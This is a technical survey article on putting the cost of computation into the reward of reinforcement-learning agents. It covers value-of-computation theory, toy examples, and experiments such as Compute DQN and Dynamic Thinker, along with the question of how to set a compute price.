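# Computational cost as part of the reward in reinforcement learning

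## Why ordinary reinforcement-learning agents do not save thought

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that its designer attaches to good and bad outcomes. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Atari games, chess and Go, that control robots, and that work through mathematics problems in words. Running such a program takes time, electricity and hardware, and two programs can differ enormously in how much of these they need to reach the same decision. The standard training objective leaves that expense out. Putting computational cost into the reward means subtracting something for computation from the total that training pushes up, so that a program can learn where further thought pays and where it does not. ("Thought" here means any computation between receiving a situation and acting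 on it. The word carries no claim about minds.)

### What the return measures

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, for instance a position on a chessboard. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy, written $\pi$, is the mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode such as one game, usually with later rewards discounted: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts at $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away counts as about 0.37. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

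$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

This sum does not depend on how the agent chose its actions. The index $t$ counts moves in the environment, which stays paused for as long as the program takes to compute the next one.

*Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes a policy from the agent, which is the program that computes it. Suppose two agents choose the same action in every state, but one takes a second per decision and the other takes a year. They have the same policy and therefore the same expected return, though anyone would choose the faster one. Wang's other example is a chess program that searches the entire game tree. It is easy to write and plays perfectly, but it would need longer than the age of the universe for most of its moves. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) had already drawn the same distinction between an "agent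 function", an abstract mapping, and the "agent program" that implements it on a particular machine.

For much of the field's history, leaving computational cost out of the reward did little harm. Many agents make one quick pass through a neural network per decision, which always takes the same amount of work. If every candidate agent uses the same amount of computation per decision, and every episode has the same number of decisions, then subtracting the computational cost lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. The omission becomes a problem for agents that plan before they move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses tree search to explore possible future moves. According to Wang, its designers gave it 800 search steps per move in training and a twentieth of its remaining time per move in test games. They thus decided by hand, for all positions at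 once, how much computation was worth using.

### Jittery agents, and two costs that look alike

Videos of trained agents often show them twitching. DeepMind's deep Q-network, an early program that learned Atari games from the screen, jerked its paddle back and forth in Breakout while the ball was nowhere near. In 2021 a forum user argued that the many viewers who took this for stupidity were judging the program by the standards of an animal. Moving uses up an animal's limited energy and risks injury, so one that trembles all day is probably ill, but the agent has no energy to conserve and cannot get hurt.

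The argument applies to thought as well as energy. A human player who lets go of the controls can rest or think about strategy. An agent with fifteen possible actions gains neither benefit by choosing "do nothing", because that is just one of the fifteen and the agent performs the same computation at every step, whichever action it picks. The author also made a more speculative point. People trade thinking against trying: if a battery does not fit, they wiggle it before they study the diagram. An agent that faces no penalty for trying and cannot think harder might do best by trying constantly, which would look like jitter to an observer.

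One reply in the comments was that jitter may still be a symptom of bad learning. If the choice flips from left to right and back while the screen hardly changes, the estimated values of those actions must be flipping too, and a good estimator should be steadier. There is some indirect support for this. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in a typical Atari set-up a few learning updates change the highest-valued action in a large fraction of states. They compared successive versions of a network during training, whereas jitter happens within one game. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, a robotics paper from 2026, gives another cause. Training adds random noise to the actions so that the agent explores, some of the resulting rapid signals happen to earn high reward, and the policy then learns them.

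Another commenter inferred that penalizing the agent for using energy should stop the jitter. The author agreed and thought that videos supported this, since the Breakout paddle seemed to move more smoothly when the ball was close, but knew of no systematic test.

Roboticists have since supplied something close to one for the cost of *movement*. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) starts from control theory. Suppose an action is a force between $-1$ and $1$. If force is not penalised, the best controller typically switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. This is roughly what the forum author had guessed. A penalty proportional to the size of the force adds a third setting, zero, and a penalty proportional to its square generally makes intermediate forces worthwhile. In simulation,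 agents free to choose any force drifted towards the extremes on several standard tasks, and agents that could use only the extremes mostly performed just as well.

Penalising movement smoothed the behaviour, but a simulated four-legged runner scored lower on its original task. On tasks where reward was rare, agents that could reduce their effort focused on that, stopped looking for the reward and ended with returns near zero. *Athena-WBC* (2026), on whole-body control of humanoid robots, reports a similar trade-off. The high-frequency share of action variation was 0.063 for the controller without smoothness terms and 0.009 for a baseline with smoothness penalties in its reward, but those penalties could also limit how well the robot tracked the motion it was copying.

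None of these penalties applies to computation. A robot that has learned to stand still runs its network just as often as one that shakes, and a chess program can think for an hour without moving a piece. The two problems raised in the forum argument therefore need different remedies. A movement penalty addresses the missing energy store, but it doesn't address the agent thinking the same amount at every step, and a smooth trajectory is no evidence that the program did less computation.

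### What a charge needs before it can work

For a cost of computation to change behaviour, the agent needs a choice that alters how much it computes, and training needs a signal of what that choice costs. Write $n_t$ for the number of computations before decision $t$, and $\lambda$ for the compute price, the amount subtracted for each. Leaving discounting aside, the agent now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t - \lambda \sum_t n_t\right].$$

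An agent with a fixed computation budget cannot learn to compute less per decision, even if its reward includes a penalty for computation. The designer has set $n_t = k$ for every decision, so the penalty for an episode of $T$ decisions is $\lambda k T$. When $T$ is fixed, this penalty is constant and does not change which policy is best. When $T$ can vary, the agent can reduce the penalty only by ending the episode sooner, so it is in effect a penalty on each move. Wang's fixed-search comparison agents, for example, were penalized for every search step but had no way to search less.

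When $\lambda = 0$, an agent that can think again whenever it likes receives no penalty for doing so. A computation that improves the decision by even a millionth of a point is therefore worth making. One that improves nothing does no worse than stopping, so training doesn't discourage it. The agent may happen to stop early, but training does nothing to preserve that behavior.

Discounting complicates this, because it can penalize thinking unintentionally. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study a decision process with added thinking actions, which earn no reward and leave the outside world unchanged. Each one uses up a time step, however, so $k$ of them multiply the value of everything still to come by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten thinking actions reduce the future return by a little under a tenth. That is 9.6 points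 if the future return is 100 and about 0.1 if it is 1, although the computer has done the same work in both cases. Discounting is therefore a poor substitute for an explicit penalty on computation. When future rewards are negative, it even favors thinking. A loss of 100 delayed by ten thinking actions counts as a loss of about 90, so an agent facing only losses does best to keep thinking forever. Hanna and Corrado assume such rewards away for that reason.

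They also prove that the optimal policy in their model never thinks. If a policy thinks $k$ times and then acts, it could have taken the same action at once and avoided discounting its reward by $\gamma^k$. But this assumes that the policy already has the right action for every state. Their example shows what happens while the policy is still improving. An agent stands in a corridor of ten positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Its initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in another. After one round of improvement, the agent first switches thought state and then walks. After four rounds it switches first only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it walks straight there. Thinking was worth the delay as long as the action the agent would take at once was worse than the one it would take after thinking.

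### The value of one more computation

The idea that deliberation should earn its keep is older than deep learning by decades. Russell and Subramanian trace it to the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1976 of finding the best decision "net of computational costs", and to the statistician I. J. Good, whose "type II" rationality of 1971 meant maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a working theory, which they collected in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation: the expected improvement in the decision from one more computation, minus what the computation costs. In the full definition, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates, the agent counts the benefits and costs of continuing optimally afterwards. If it can compute only once more, the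 expression is simple. Let $\mu_i$ be the current estimate of the worth of action $i$, $\mu_i'$ the estimate after the computation, and $c$ the cost. Then

$$\text{value of computation} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - c.$$

A model from Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, gives numbers small enough to check by hand. An agent must choose between two moves. Move A is known to win half the time. Move B is untried, and its chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, so its estimate is also 0.5. The agent can act now, for an expected 0.5, or first run one rollout of B, an imagined line of play that ends in a win or a loss. After a simulated win the estimate for B rises to 2/3 and the agent picks B. After a simulated loss it falls to 1/3 and the agent picks A. Each result is equally likely, so the expected worth of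 the decision becomes

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 0.583.$$

The rollout gains 1/12, or about 0.083. The agent should therefore run it if the penalty for computing it is 0.05, but move at once if the penalty is 0.10.

If move A wins nine times in ten, and one simulated win would raise the estimate for move B only to 2/3, the agent will pick A whatever the simulation shows. The rollout therefore has no value, however little compute it takes. A computation has value only if it might change the choice, so uncertainty about B is not enough to justify one.

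In the original case, one more rollout after the first can at most make the two moves' estimated values equal, so by the formula above its gain is zero. Two more rollouts can still be worthwhile. Suppose the first was a win. The agent runs a second, and runs a third only if the second is a loss. Two losses would lower B's estimated value to 2/5, and the agent would choose A instead. This plan gains 1/60 on average and uses an average of one and a third rollouts, so it is worthwhile whenever a rollout costs less than 1/80. A rule that looks only one computation ahead would stop too soon. Hay and colleagues prove that this rule errs only by stopping too soon, since the optimal policy computes wherever the rule recommends computing. They also bound the total number of rollouts under the optimal policy. In this example the bound is $0.25/c - 3$, which is 22 when each rollout costs 0.01 and zero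 when each costs 1/12.

Planning such sequences requires a metalevel decision process. Its states include what the agent has computed so far. Its actions include the available computations, each with a reward of $-c$, and stopping to make the move that currently looks best. Hay and colleagues show that the value of any policy in this process is the expected worth of the move it finally makes, minus $c$ times the expected number of computations. Thinking can be optimal here, unlike in Hanna and Corrado's model, because the agent does not know B's worth until it has simulated B, and no policy available to it could have stored the answer.

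A metalevel decision process is itself a Markov decision process, so the usual reinforcement-learning methods apply. Computations are actions and their costs are part of the reward, so the agent can choose whether to compute and is penalized when it does. Making that choice also takes computation, which creates a regress that designers usually cut short by using a decision procedure that needs little computation. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes an early success of this approach, an Othello program that chose its search steps by their estimated utility. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions with the same evaluation function.

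### What extra computation can buy

These points matter because more thought can improve decisions, in some cases without limit. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show this in *On Computation and Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a bound on its running time. For suitable bounds, where the larger grows sufficiently faster than the smaller, there is a decision process whose optimal policy runs within the larger bound and on which every policy limited to the smaller bound does arbitrarily worse. A second theorem shows that a policy with too little computation can match the best policy on every training task and still fail on longer tasks of the same kind.

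Ghugare and colleagues used a network that repeats a block for one or more steps, so computation can increase without adding parameters. More repetition usually helped across 31 tasks. On the harder box-moving and manipulation problems, performance was up to ten times better with ten steps than with one. Repetition helped only marginally in navigation, and performance on the discrete puzzles often peaked at five steps. More computation and parameters alone do not explain the gains. On a version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one switch flips its neighbours, the ten-step network solved 72.3% of the training tasks, while a deep residual network with about twice the computation and five times the parameters solved 0.3%.

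Their most useful measurement here shows when computation mattered. In a box-moving task, they temporarily cut an agent from five computation steps to one and recorded how much return it lost. They call this loss the "value of compute", though it is only the benefit half of the value of computation because it leaves out the computational cost. The loss peaked in the first half of the episode, where a wrong move can be hard to undo, and fell towards zero as the last boxes went into place. The agent nonetheless ran the same number of steps in every state, a limitation they acknowledge.

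Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) take up that limitation in *Looped Actor*. They construct a family of problems in which easy states are common and hard ones rare. A policy with a fixed running time must run long enough on every input to handle the hardest state, which takes more than $n^2$ machine steps for problems of size $n$. A policy that adapts to the state gets the same return with an average running time that grows only in proportion to $n$. Their trained agent repeats a block of its network until the probabilities it assigns to its actions stop changing by more than a set threshold. In the games it won on Boxoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. The agent uses less computation on easy positions, but it did not learn to do so from its reward. The designers chose the threshold, training sends no gradient through the decision to stop, and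 using fewer repetitions does not increase the return.

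## The case for charging a price for each computation

Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, start from a controller that turns a solar panel to follow the sun. The controller runs on the panel's own electricity, so whatever it uses to work out an angle never reaches the grid. Let $r_t^{\text{task}}$ be the energy that the panel gathers in one time step and $c_t$ the energy that the computer uses. The owner can sell only the difference, so the reward should be the difference:

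$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - c_t.$$

Suppose a better angle would bring in an extra 50 joules before the next decision, and finding it takes 80. A controller trained on gathered energy alone would do the calculation anyway, and the owner would have 30 joules less to sell. (The motor that turns the panel uses electricity too. That is a cost of moving, and it would need a term of its own.)

Computation has a cost in every other system too, though it is not always as visible. Designers usually weigh that cost themselves, as AlphaZero's designers did when they fixed its number of search steps. If the reward includes the cost, the agent can weigh it in each situation, using the same learning method it uses for everything else.

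There is also an argument for charging the same price in every position. If one more computation would gain 3 points in one position and 1 point in another, moving one computation from the second to the first gains 2 points without increasing total computation. If the gains shrink as computation continues, no such swap can help an agent that keeps computing in each position until the next computation would gain less than $\lambda$.

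### The ticket machine

The forum essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* uses a toy problem to show the effect of charging for each computation. A machine prints tickets. Each ticket costs $c$ and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player prints as many as she likes and then cashes in the best one. Printing a ticket represents thinking up and evaluating one more plan, and the number on it represents how good that plan would be.

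Let $x$ be the best ticket so far. The next one beats it with probability $1-x$, and when it does, the average improvement is $(1-x)/2$. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{2},$$

and the player should stop once this is no more than $c$, which happens when $x$ reaches $1-\sqrt{2c}$.

If the price is 0.02 per ticket, she should stop once she prints a ticket worth at least 0.8. One ticket in five is that good, so on average she prints five and pays 0.10. The ticket she cashes in is worth between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average, so she nets 0.8. If the price is 0.08, she should stop at 0.6. She then prints 2.5 tickets on average, pays 0.20, cashes in a ticket worth 0.8 and nets 0.6. Quadrupling the price halves the number of tickets she prints and doubles the total she pays. If the price is above 0.5, she shouldn't print any tickets, because the first one is worth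 only 0.5 on average.

A player who had to fix the number of tickets in advance would do worse. The best of $n$ tickets averages $n/(n+1)$, so at a price of 0.02 this player should buy six tickets, for an average net of 0.737, compared with 0.8 for the first player. At a price of 0.08 the best choice is three tickets, for a net of 0.51 compared with 0.6. The first player does better by stopping after a lucky ticket and continuing otherwise. Larger prizes also justify more tickets. If the machine paid ten times as much and still charged 0.08 a ticket, the first player would print about eight on average, stopping only at a ticket worth at least 87% of the maximum.

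Under her rule, the player looks only one ticket ahead. Looking one step ahead made an agent stop too soon in the rollout example of Hay and colleagues, but it is safe here because the player keeps her best ticket. Since $x$ never falls, the gain from another draw never rises, so a ticket that isn't worth its price now won't be worth it later. Past bad luck makes no difference, so she is in the same position after twenty poor tickets as after one.

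The essay is motivated by safety. Its author hoped that a penalty on thinking would make a powerful optimiser settle for a good enough plan, as the player does, while still maximising its expected utility. The essay also adds a complication that the machine leaves out: a penalty on *all* computation applies to carrying out a plan as well as choosing it. It therefore favours plans that are simple to execute, and a designer may not be able to adjust one effect without the other.

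### Two early versions

The idea of training a neural network with a penalty on computation is about a decade old. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) used networks that can process the same input several times before answering, with an extra output that determines when to halt. He added a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant $\tau$ times roughly the number of passes. Graves notes that without this penalty, the network would tend to continue for as long as possible. This was supervised learning, with prediction error in place of reward, but the trade-off is the same.

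One of his tasks was to judge whether a list of up to 64 values contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to one pass got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. With adaptive passes and a $\tau$ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%, and the more successful networks used more passes on longer lists. A network that predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time used extra passes at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. It did not use extra passes on ID numbers, which agrees with the value of computation, because the digits are uncertain but no amount of computation would help to predict them.

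Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, brought a similar penalty into reinforcement learning. Their agent chooses among options, which are courses of action that last for several steps. Each time it ends one option and has to pick another, a "deliberation cost" $\eta$ is subtracted from its reward, so longer options spread the penalty over more steps. In Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, the agent learned to end its option at every step when there was no deliberation cost. Adding the cost led it to keep to one option along a corridor and end it at junctions, where it had a decision to make.

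Harb and colleagues assume that following an option takes a negligible or constant amount of computation. But in their Atari agent, a neural network still chose the action and checked whether to end the option at every step. The penalty for reconsidering made the agent follow each option for longer, although this saved little computation.

### Compute DQN

The agent that Orenstein and colleagues built saves computation. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), with some modern refinements to its training. DQN learns to estimate the future return $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and normally plays the action with the highest estimate. Atari games run at 60 frames a second and DQN chooses an action every five frames, so it makes 12 decisions a second, whatever is happening in the game.

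Compute DQN chooses an action and holds it for 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps of five frames each, so it has 24 choices in a game with six actions. If it picks "right" for 4 steps, it holds the joystick to the right for 20 frames before deciding again. During those frames, it doesn't process the screen or run its network. It can make between 1.5 and 12 decisions a second.

Each decision costs $c$, whatever duration the agent picks, and the steps in between cost nothing. Suppose the agent chooses option $o_t$, with a duration of $\tau$ steps (not Graves's constant). Training then moves the old estimate $Q(s_t,o_t)$ towards

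$$-c+\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}+\gamma^{\tau}V, \qquad\text{where } V \text{ is the highest value of any option in the state reached after } \tau \text{ steps.}$$

Unlike ordinary DQN, this subtracts the charge once at the start, sums all the rewards that arrive while the option runs, and discounts the value of the next state by $\gamma^\tau$ instead of $\gamma$. Without that last change, a reward 40 frames away would count as if it were five frames away, and long options would look better than they are.

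Holding a direction for four steps costs $c$ if the agent decides once. If it decides again at every step, the discounted cost is $c(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3)$, or about $3.94c$ with $\gamma=0.99$. Short options are therefore better only when the chance to change course within those four steps is worth more than $2.94c$.

Orenstein and colleagues, who presented the work at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, tested DQN and Compute DQN on 46 Atari games, with ten runs per game. Each run lasted 40 million decisions, which is 200 million frames for DQN and more for Compute DQN, because it skips more frames. The researchers set a separate price for computation in each game.

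Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions a second, which is not far from the pace of a professional StarCraft player. It scored higher than DQN on 75% of the games, with the largest gain in Amidar (487%) and the largest loss in Demon Attack (30%). On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the geometric mean of the scores was 189% for DQN and 233% for Compute DQN.

Surprisingly, scores rose with a penalty on computation, but the penalty itself may have little to do with the increase. Earlier researchers had found that repeating actions can help an agent explore and make it easier to learn which action earned a reward. Orenstein and colleagues therefore trained another DQN that always decided 4 times a second, slightly more often than Compute DQN's average. Compute DQN still scored higher on 61% of 44 games, with a geometric mean of 225% against 202%. Making DQN decide less often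 thus seems to account for part of the improvement, though the two comparisons cover slightly different sets of games.

Compute DQN's remaining advantage could come from choosing a suitable average decision rate for each game, from varying its rate within a game, or both. A DQN fixed at 4 decisions a second can do neither. A fairer test of the benefit of varying the rate within a game would fix DQN in each game at the average rate Compute DQN learned for that game, but the paper doesn't include one.

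They also applied the method to Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. Compute Rainbow beat Rainbow on 57% of games, a much narrower margin, but it made only about 2 decisions a second, a sixfold reduction. The better learner apparently found more decisions it could skip.

### When the agent decides more often

Orenstein and colleagues examined when one trained agent in each of three games made its decisions. In Pong, the agent decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often after hitting it back. In Breakout, the agent's decision rate did not change with the first small increases in ball speed. It rose when the ball sped up further and again when the paddle shrank, and it fell when the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks. In Asterix, where the player collects objects that cross the screen in waves, the agent decided more often during the dense, fast waves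 and less often between them. These are only three hand-picked games with one agent each, but the agents made more decisions when timing mattered, as one would hope.

The agents got there in different ways depending on the game. In Pong, the decision rate fell only after the agent was already playing well. In Breakout and Asterix, it fell sharply at the start. In Breakout it halved within the first million decisions, before the agent had learned to score much. At that stage, extra decisions earned almost nothing but still incurred the charge, so the agent could improve its reward fastest by deciding less often. As the agent got better, extra decisions began to earn points and the rate rose again.

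With a price on computation, an agent can therefore learn to compute less before it has learned what computation is useful for. The simulated robots that Seyde and colleagues penalised for effort had a similar problem, and they never recovered on tasks with rare rewards. One likely reason the Breakout agent recovered is that it could not stop making decisions altogether. Even at its slowest, it made 1.5 decisions a second and kept playing, so it continued to collect experience.

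The clearest evidence that the price causes the saving comes from experiments that varied it. For the same three games, Orenstein and colleagues trained agents at a tenth, a fifth, five times and ten times the original price, with ten runs of 10 million decisions each. Higher prices led to fewer decisions, and as the price approached zero the agents moved back towards 12 decisions a second. If agents preferred long options regardless of price, those trained at low prices would have used them too. High prices also lowered scores in Breakout and Asterix but hardly affected them in Pong, so most of the decisions that DQN makes in Pong must be superfluous.

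Language models can show the same pattern. *Learning When to Plan (2025)* describes an agent that lost 0.001 or 0.005 of reward for each token of explicit planning it wrote. With either penalty, it learned to plan less often and more briefly, and its score changed little.

However, when Compute DQN holds an action for 20 frames, it saves three decisions and also three looks at the screen. If the charge were for looking instead of computing, the rewards would be identical and the agent would learn the same behaviour. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning (2023)* describes an agent that also chooses an action and a number of repeats, and does so to reduce measurements as well as decisions. Compute DQN can decide less often, but it cannot spend more computation on any one decision, because each takes a single pass through a network of fixed size.

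### A tree search that can stop

Dynamic Thinker, the agent Wang built, controls how much computation it uses to plan a single move. It modifies Thinker, a tree-search program from 2023 in which a neural network steers the search. At each step, the network picks a planning action, either moving to a possible next state in the search tree or jumping back to the root to try another branch. Each step takes a small, constant amount of computation. Thinker has to make a real move after a fixed number of steps.

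Wang added one more thinking action, "finish search", which the agent can choose at any point based on what the search has found so far. The agent's next action is then a real one. Every step subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward, including the step that makes the move. The outside world does not change during the search, so nearly all of the penalty is for computation and none of it is for observing the world.

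The test was a small packing puzzle, the knapsack problem. The agent has nine items, each with a weight and a value, and a bag that can hold a total weight of 20. It adds one item at a time, and an episode often ends after three or four. A perfect packing earns 1 in total, and the agent loses points for trying to add an item that doesn't fit or is already in the bag. Two variants add a bonus of 1 or 2 for a perfect packing, so a small mistake greatly reduces the reward.

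For comparison, Wang trained versions of Thinker with fixed search lengths of 3, 4, 6, 9, 13 and 19 steps. At each price he compared Dynamic Thinker with whichever of these had the best return after paying for its search. That is a demanding standard, because a designer would have to train all six to find out which one to use. A selection of the results, with returns net of the charge:

| Task | Price per step | Dynamic Thinker: net return | Best fixed search: net return | Dynamic Thinker: steps per move | Best fixed search: steps per move |
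|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.0001 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 7.9 | 19 |
| No bonus | 0.0005 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 4.5 | 9 |
| No bonus | 0.002 | 0.933 | 0.900 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0 | 1.938 | 1.933 | 7.2 | 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 1.839 | 6.9 | 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 1.600 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 2.767 | 19.8 | 19 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.00025 | 2.717 | 2.749 | 19.5 | 19 |
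| Bonus of 2 | 0.0005 | 2.789 | 2.731 | 9.8 | 19 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.002 | 2.710 | 2.643 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.008 | 2.108 | 2.389 | 7.3 | 9 |

Without a bonus, Dynamic Thinker did better at all six prices that Wang tried, while using between one third and two thirds as many search steps per move. With a bonus of 1, it did better at every price except the highest. With a bonus of 2, it did better at the middle prices but worse at the lowest and highest.

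The losses are failures of training and don't count against the objective. At a price of 0.008, Dynamic Thinker could have netted about 1.600 on the first bonus task by searching for nine steps before every move, as the best fixed agent did, but it netted 1.212. Its total charge for search was only about 0.1 (3.8 steps for each of three or four moves, at 0.008 a step), which is too small to explain the gap. It mostly lost score, probably because it gave up the search it needed to win the bonus. This looks like the early drop in Breakout, except that here the agent didn't recover.

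An agent can also do worse when computation is free. With a bonus of 2 and no price on computation, the agent searched for almost 20 steps per move and earned 2.672. At a price of 0.0005 per step, it searched half as much and earned 2.789, even after the charge was deducted. Extra search can't lower the score of an agent that uses it well, so the agent with free computation must have used it badly. Perhaps a small price helps training by discouraging pointless steps, which make it harder to tell which steps mattered. Wang reports the effect as a surprise and doesn't test an explanation.

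Some of Dynamic Thinker's lead over fixed search on the second bonus task may be noise. An optimal agent's net return can't rise with the price, because the agent could behave the same way at the lower price and be charged less. Yet Dynamic Thinker's net return rises several times as the price increases, for instance from 2.731 at a price of 0.001 to 2.768 at 0.0015. Swings between neighbouring prices are about as large as some of its leads over fixed search, so those leads deserve less weight than the smaller but consistent ones on the plain task.

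With the same program and the same kind of charge, the agent searched on opposite schedules in two versions of the task, and nobody had to write either schedule by hand. On the plain task, at a price of 0.0005, the agent did not search before the first item and searched more as the bag filled up. With a bonus of 2, at a price of 0.0015, it often used the maximum of 20 steps before the first item and fewer after that. Wang's explanation is that one wrong item at the start can put the bonus out of reach, whereas on the plain task search may be most useful near the end, when few combinations remain.

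### What number to charge

In the solar-panel example, the price comes from the electricity meter. None of the experiments had a comparable source for the price. Graves noted the difficulty in 2016. His networks were quite sensitive to the time penalty $\tau$, and he saw no obvious way to choose it unless computing time and errors had a common measure, such as money.

Harb and colleagues also interpret the price as the multiplier that turns a limit on total deliberation into a penalty, for a designer who wants the highest return within that limit. In principle the designer could choose the limit and let it determine the price. Harb and colleagues instead tried a range of prices, and the results did not change steadily with the price. One version of their agent scored 700 on Asterix at a price of 0.010, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.030. They also found that the same price has less effect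 in games with large rewards, as one would expect, since a charge of 0.02 matters far less when a decision is worth a thousand points than when it is worth a tenth of a point.

Orenstein and colleagues had to deal with exactly this, since Atari scores run from a few points in Pong to hundreds of thousands in Atlantis. They trained an ordinary DQN on each game first and divided its return by the number of decisions it had made:

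$$c=\frac{\text{DQN's return}}{\text{DQN's number of decisions}}.$$

If a game's designer multiplied all its scores by ten, $c$ would also rise tenfold and the trade-off would stay the same, which solves the problem of scale. But this price is very high, because it reduces DQN's net score to zero. If DQN scores 300 points in 3,000 decisions, $c$ is 0.1 and the total charge is 300. An agent that matches DQN's score at 3.6 decisions a second instead of 12 makes 900 decisions in the same playing time, so its charge is 90 and its net score is 210. An agent that scores only 120 points, at the slowest possible rate, makes 375 decisions and has a net score of 82.5. By this measure it is clearly better than DQN, even though it scores 60% fewer points.

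The formula works less well where DQN plays badly. If DQN's return is close to zero, so is the price, and the agent has almost no reason to save computation. If the return is negative, the price is negative too, so subtracting it gives the agent a small reward for every decision it makes.

That can happen in Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning (2015)* reports that an older DQN averaged −21.6 in Double Dunk, −3.8 in Ice Hockey and −2.3 in Tennis. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment (2017)* explains why such games are hard, using Tennis as an example. Random play in Tennis is more likely to lose points than to win them, and many simpler agents learn to stay put.

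The prices for Compute DQN came from a more modern DQN, which may have scored better. Still, the savings fit the worry in two of the three games. Judging by the number of frames each agent played in training, Compute DQN averaged about 9.2 decisions a second in Double Dunk and 8.6 in Ice Hockey, the two smallest savings of all 46 games. It averaged 5.3 in Tennis, which doesn't fit, and 1.8 in Freeway. An agent that earned something for every decision should have ended up close to 12, so a price near zero would explain Double Dunk and Ice Hockey at least as well as a negative one. Either way, the average of 3.6 mixes games in which each decision carried a high price with some in which it may have carried none.

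The formula therefore sets a low price on computation where the baseline is weak and a high price where it is strong, regardless of what the computation actually costs. Orenstein and colleagues acknowledge this. They would expect the price in a real application to reflect the actual trade-off, and they treat theirs as a parameter that a designer can raise or lower.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, use options and a deliberation cost, like Harb and colleagues. They show that the obvious way for an agent to learn this cost, adjusting it to maximise the return after charges, fails. For any given behaviour, that return is the task return minus the charges, so it is highest when the charges are zero, and training drives the cost to zero.

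Their alternative ties the cost to the values the agent has learned. The cost of ending an option is the amount by which its value exceeds that of the best other option, or zero if another is at least as good. In a simulated game of steering a ball around obstacles, they moved the goal halfway through training. Over the next ten episodes, the agent reached the new goal 52% of the time, against 18% for an agent with a fixed cost, though results varied widely across each agent's ten runs.

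This charge looks promising as a way to teach an agent when to persist, but it would be wrong as a price for computation. It is high when leaving an option would be a mistake and zero when the agent has something better to switch to, even though the computer does the same work in both cases.

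## The case for letting the world move on while the agent thinks

The designers in the previous section had to decide how heavily to penalize computation, and apart from the solar panel's electricity meter they had little to base that decision on. If the world keeps moving while the agent computes, nobody has to set a penalty. In Pac-Man, the ghosts keep moving while the player decides where to turn, and in Tetris, the piece keeps falling while the player considers where to put it. Late decisions lead to lower scores, so an agent can learn from the score alone when a better decision is worth the wait. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and contrasts it with "artificial reward shaping", meaning penalties that a designer adds to the reward.

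### What a second of thought costs

The opportunity cost of time is the reward an agent forgoes by thinking instead of acting. It is roughly the number of seconds spent thinking multiplied by the reward the agent could otherwise have earned per second.

To see where this comes from, suppose an agent makes one decision after another, indefinitely, and tries to earn as much reward per second as possible. Acting takes $b$ seconds per decision and each computation takes $\delta$ seconds. A decision made after $n$ computations earns $R(n)$ on average, and each computation adds less than the one before. The agent's reward rate is then

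$$\rho = \frac{R(n)}{b+n\delta}.$$

One more computation adds its gain to the top of this fraction and $\delta$ to the bottom. The rate rises only if the gain exceeds $\rho\delta$, so $\rho\delta$ takes the place of the compute price $\lambda$.

Suppose a quick decision earns 6 points, and a second of thought raises that to 8. If acting takes 2 seconds, an agent that never stops to think earns 3 points a second and one that always does earns 2.67, so thinking lowers its rate. If acting takes 5 seconds, the rates are 1.2 and 1.33, so thinking raises its rate. The computation and its benefit are the same in both cases, but the second spent thinking could otherwise have earned 3 points in the faster task and only 1.2 in the slower one.

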